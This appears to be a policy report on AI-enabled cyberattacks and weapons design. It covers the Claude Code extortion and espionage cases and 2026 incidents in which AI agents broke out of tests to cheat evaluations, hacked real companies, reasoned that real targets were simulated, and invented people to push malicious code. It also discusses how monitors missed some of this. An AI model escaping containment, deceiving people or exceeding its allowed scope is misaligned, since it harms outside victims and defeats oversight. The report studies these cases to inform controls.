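In her prepared Senate statement, Gabbard said "cyber actors" used an AI tool in August 2025 to extort governments, health and emergency services, and religious institutions. Her list of victims matches a case in Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025), published that month. A criminal used Claude Code, the company's programming agent, to steal data and threaten to publish it. The operation potentially affected at least 17 organizations within about a month. Ransom demands typically ranged from $75,000 to $500,000 in Bitcoin.

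The person chose the aim, supplied preferred methods, and falsely told Claude that the work was authorized security testing. In a simulated example that Anthropic published with the case, the person has also switched off the tool's requests for confirmation. Claude searched for vulnerable organizations, worked inside their networks and sorted the stolen files. It also made decisions that a gang's leaders would once have made, such as which data to take and how much a victim could afford to pay.

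Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), published three months later, described people as still "very much in the loop" in this operation. Both descriptions can be true, because a person directed the campaign while the software made many of the choices within it. The phrase "in the loop" therefore reveals little about who decided what.

Neither ODNI's text of Gabbard's remarks nor Anthropic's account attributes the operation to a country, but Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026) called it "China-run". The label may come from a separate case in Anthropic's August report, which does involve a Chinese actor. The extortionist in the simulated example asks for replies in Russian, which does not establish anyone's nationality but does not support the Chinese label either.

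### An espionage campaign with people at a few checkpoints

Anthropic's November report mainly describes an operation that the company detected in mid-September and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted about 30 organizations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that the group got into a handful of them.

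Claude did an estimated 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work by itself, sometimes performing several operations a second. People chose the targets and approved a few important steps: moving from looking at a network to breaking into it, using stolen credentials to go further, and deciding which data to keep. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and the human operator for two to ten minutes. In another, Claude spent two to six hours on a database before a person spent five to twenty minutes reviewing the results.

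By the standards of the Pentagon's directive, this operation was fairly controlled. A person selected every target and approved each escalation, and an American unit that worked the same way could truthfully say that humans made the important decisions. But Anthropic had lost control of how its product was used. The hackers got Claude to cooperate by presenting the work as defensive testing, and many of the tasks looked legitimate when viewed alone, so a reviewer who approved them one at a time might have passed them all.

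The hackers also had a practical reason to check Claude's work. It often overstated its findings and sometimes made things up, such as credentials that did not work. Anthropic calls these errors an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks, but they are an unreliable safeguard because models will become more accurate.

The same way of working has since spread. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In most of its cyber cases, AI carried out or coordinated the operation, while people set the targets and reviewed the stolen data. In one case, AI agents did nearly all the work of collecting access credentials from more than 40 organizations in about 34 hours. These are the most notable cases Anthropic found, not typical ones, so they are weak evidence of how common such operations are.

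### AI agents that entered real systems during tests

In the 2025 cases, people wanted the software to break in. In several 2026 incidents, AI agents entered real organizations' systems although nobody had asked them to.

In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a secure test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The models did this to cheat on an evaluation, according to *OpenAI says its AI models secretly broke out of a secure test* (Kahn and Forlini, 2026). OpenAI called it an "unprecedented cyber incident", according to *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (Fatimah, 2026). The models ran their own code on 41 Hugging Face servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026). They also read 956 stored secrets in OpenAI's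 own systems, including credentials for a tool the company used to watch for intruders.

Anthropic found four incidents of its own, involving four Claude models and seven test runs. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. The models attacked real organizations while trying to complete their exercises. In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems installed.

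The models responded differently to signs that something was wrong:

- Mythos 5 kept saying that it was in a simulation, despite considerable evidence against this. When researchers replayed the incident with stronger hints, it carried on, and it stopped only when the proof was unambiguous.
- An internal research model stopped as soon as it realized that its target was real. In most replays it kept attacking, so the good outcome may have been luck.
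- Claude Opus 4.7 recognized that it was attacking a real company and assumed that this was part of the exercise. It attacked much less often in replays that contained clues that nobody had authorized the attack.

The *Incident Report* from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes a similar problem from that month. AISI ran a cyber challenge 122 times with seven models, this time with internet access deliberately on and the companies' misuse filters off. In ten runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organizations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the worst case, an agent submitted malicious code to a public software project and invented people to press for its approval. The project's maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

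AISI's staff stopped the runs within an hour of a security alert, but some of the activity had begun three days earlier. Someone who was not involved in the test prevented the worst outcome. Military planners could not rely on a careful outsider to do the same.

### Limits that do not depend on the model

In most of the incidents, no one had clearly prohibited what the agents did, so the incidents do not show that the agents ignored their orders. Anthropic's testers wrongly told the models that there was no internet access and never listed the systems that were in bounds. AISI had not told its agents to leave outsiders alone, because it was unclear whether models trained to behave well needed that instruction.

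In follow-up experiments, Anthropic built a simulated exercise that a model could solve only by going outside the stated limits. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80 percent of runs, and two newer models did so in about 30 percent. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that real people would be harmed. Models from other companies showed similar problems, though less strongly.

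These were simulations, and Anthropic's models attacked only after correctly stating that they were in one. They might behave better in a real operation. But an agent that is free to decide for itself that its surroundings are fake can use the same reasoning to set aside almost any rule. AISI (2026) concluded that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected.

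The replays with Opus 4.7 suggest that clear instructions are still worth giving. A cyber unit would also need network equipment that blocks every address outside the approved target, credentials that expire, and a monitor that can halt the program. A person could then approve any step that would damage something or shut it down. The monitor should watch what the agent does as well as what it writes. Anthropic found that a type of monitor that reads a model's reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's reasoning that nothing was real. Anthropic's newer monitors, which block actions as they happen, caught this behavior reliably. OpenAI's agents got through a technical barrier, which is a reason to use several.

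A test laboratory can isolate its machines from outside networks, but an offensive cyber operation has to enter someone else's network. Once a program is running there, its operators may lose contact with it, just as jamming can cut off a munition. An expiry date would then serve the same purpose as a munition's self-destruct mechanism. This danger predates AI agents. In 2017, Russian military hackers released a destructive program called NotPetya against Ukraine, and it spread to companies around the world.

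### Whether AI favors attackers or defenders

Gabbard told senators that both attackers and defenders were using AI to work faster and more effectively. Which side gains more affects how much people can safely slow operations down.

The argument that AI favors attackers rests on how much work each side has to do. Anthropic's 2026 report concludes that individuals can now run campaigns that needed many skilled people a year earlier. It also describes a suspected Russian espionage group whose AI agents automatically rebuilt its tools whenever security products detected them. Detection used to delay attackers. If rebuilding takes minutes, most of the work falls on defenders, who have to find the new version.

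Defenders have advantages too. They own the systems under attack, can search them for flaws before anyone else does, and can protect every user of a program with one fix. Hugging Face used a Chinese AI model, running on its own machines, to counter the OpenAI agents, according to TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI models escaped containment, hacked major AI application library* (2026). Anthropic used Claude to analyze the evidence from the 2025 espionage campaign. It argues that the abilities attackers misuse are also crucial for defense, though it has an interest in that argument because it sells those abilities.

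The published cases probably overstate attackers' strength, because they include successful break-ins but not the flaws that were repaired in time. Attackers probably still have the advantage for now against organizations that are slow to fix flaws. Software can find a flaw in minutes, but a hospital may need weeks to schedule a time to take its machines offline. The targets in the August 2025 case included health providers and emergency services. A large software company with good engineers is in a much better position, and AI may eventually make its products harder to attack than ever.

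Defenders can also automate more safely. If a program wrongly blocks an employee's account overnight, someone can restore it in the morning. A program that strikes back is far more dangerous, because attackers often work through hijacked computers, and the program might hit one that belongs to a clinic. A government can therefore let software defend its own networks at full speed and still require a person to approve any counterattack, as it could with a ship's guns.

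### What AI contributes to weapons design

The suspected Russian group also stole the complete development software for a drone's vision system, so a cyber operation can supply a weapons designer directly. AI can then help with the design work itself. Most of the methods are already common in civilian engineering:

| Task | What AI does | What people still have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Approximates slow physical calculations, so engineers can compare more designs | Check the results against real tests |
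| Materials | Predicts which untried materials are likely to be light, strong or resistant to heat | Make the materials and test them |
| Engineering | Proposes parts that meet set limits on weight and strength | Choose the limits and judge whether a factory can make the part |
| Software | Writes, tests and revises code | Decide what the code should do and try it on real equipment |

The best public evidence on weapons design concerns software. In Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026), researchers asked AI models to write steering code for a simulated drone, test it and improve it after each flight. In the easiest setting, the best model's drone hit its target in 80 percent of launches. Across all nine settings, the best model's drone hit in 20 percent of launches and the weakest model's in less than 1 percent. No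 model consistently solved the hardest settings.

Within a dozen test flights, the models did work that used to require scarce specialists, though a drone that misses four times out of five in simulation is a poor weapon. Anthropic notes that nothing substitutes for testing real hardware and that access to materials and manufacturing equipment still limits what people can build. Some customers evidently find the help useful already. Anthropic's September report includes attempts to use Claude on software for conventional weapons design, which the company described as a new kind of abuse, according to The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*.

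For an army that uses AI lawfully, the greater risk is a hidden mistake. A design can score well because of a flaw in the simulator, and an AI system that tries thousands of versions is more likely to find such a flaw than an engineer who tries ten. For example, if the simulation contains no civilian radar, code that cannot tell civilian radar from military radar may still get an excellent score.

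### Chemical, biological and nuclear weapons

US intelligence agencies have said little in public about AI and weapons of mass destruction. In 2024 they listed new chemical weapons among AI's possible harms, a development Defense One calls hypothetical. The AI passages in their 2025 assessment covered other subjects, and the section on weapons of mass destruction in the 2026 assessment does not refer to AI.

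That section does warn that advances in biotechnology, including bioinformatics and synthetic biology, could lead to new biological threats or an accidental release. Bioinformatics is the analysis of biological data by computer, and much of it now uses AI, so the omission of AI may be partly a matter of wording. The agencies also describe several countries expanding and modernizing their nuclear arsenals, but don't connect this to AI.

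Anthropic has been more explicit, and counts biological misuse among the seven areas of harm in its September report. The New York Times headline sensibly refers to "possible efforts" to build biological weapons, because a suspicious series of questions does not show that somebody had the skills, equipment or materials to make anything.

The Pentagon's standard of human judgment would not help with chemical or biological weapons. Treaties ban them outright, so an officer who carefully approved each use would still be committing a crime, and no one could recall a disease after releasing it. People can control these weapons only by keeping others from making them.

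### Access, testing and review before production

People can control AI-assisted design at three points before a weapon exists in any numbers.

| Control | Who exercises it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Access to AI models, data and materials | AI companies, researchers and suppliers | People can download and alter some capable models |
| Testing | Engineers and military testers | Simulators contain errors, and real tests are slow |
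| Review before production | Officials, commanders and lawyers | The strictest American review covers only some autonomous weapons |

AI companies can refuse dangerous requests and close the accounts of people who make them. They can do neither with an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run privately. In Anthropic's drone test, the best open-weight model hit the target in only 1.6 percent of launches, but such models are improving. Developers can also leave dangerous material out of the training data. AISI reported in October that this worked well for models of proteins, but that further training could undo it. AISI has tested whether AI coding agents can rebuild biological tools from published papers. Where they can, restricting access to the original tool gives less protection, and controls on materials and equipment, which software cannot copy, matter more.

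Testing is the most important control for a government's own weapons. Testers should use a different simulator from the designers', then fly the real munition past a real civilian radar. They will also have more to do. If AI lets a small company produce ten designs in the time it once needed for one, all ten will need testing. Yet the Pentagon is seeking to shrink its testing office.

The last control is the decision to start production. An ordinary bomb that engineers designed with AI contains no AI, so neither the Pentagon's senior review of autonomous weapons nor the government's planned methods for testing AI systems would necessarily cover it. It would still go through the usual tests and legal review. The officials who approve production could reasonably also ask the manufacturer which parts of the design came from AI and which of those have been tested outside a simulator.

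That approval covers only the design as it stood when it was approved. Testers would have to repeat the flight past the civilian radar each time the manufacturer rewrote the munition's matching code, and AI makes such changes quick and cheap.
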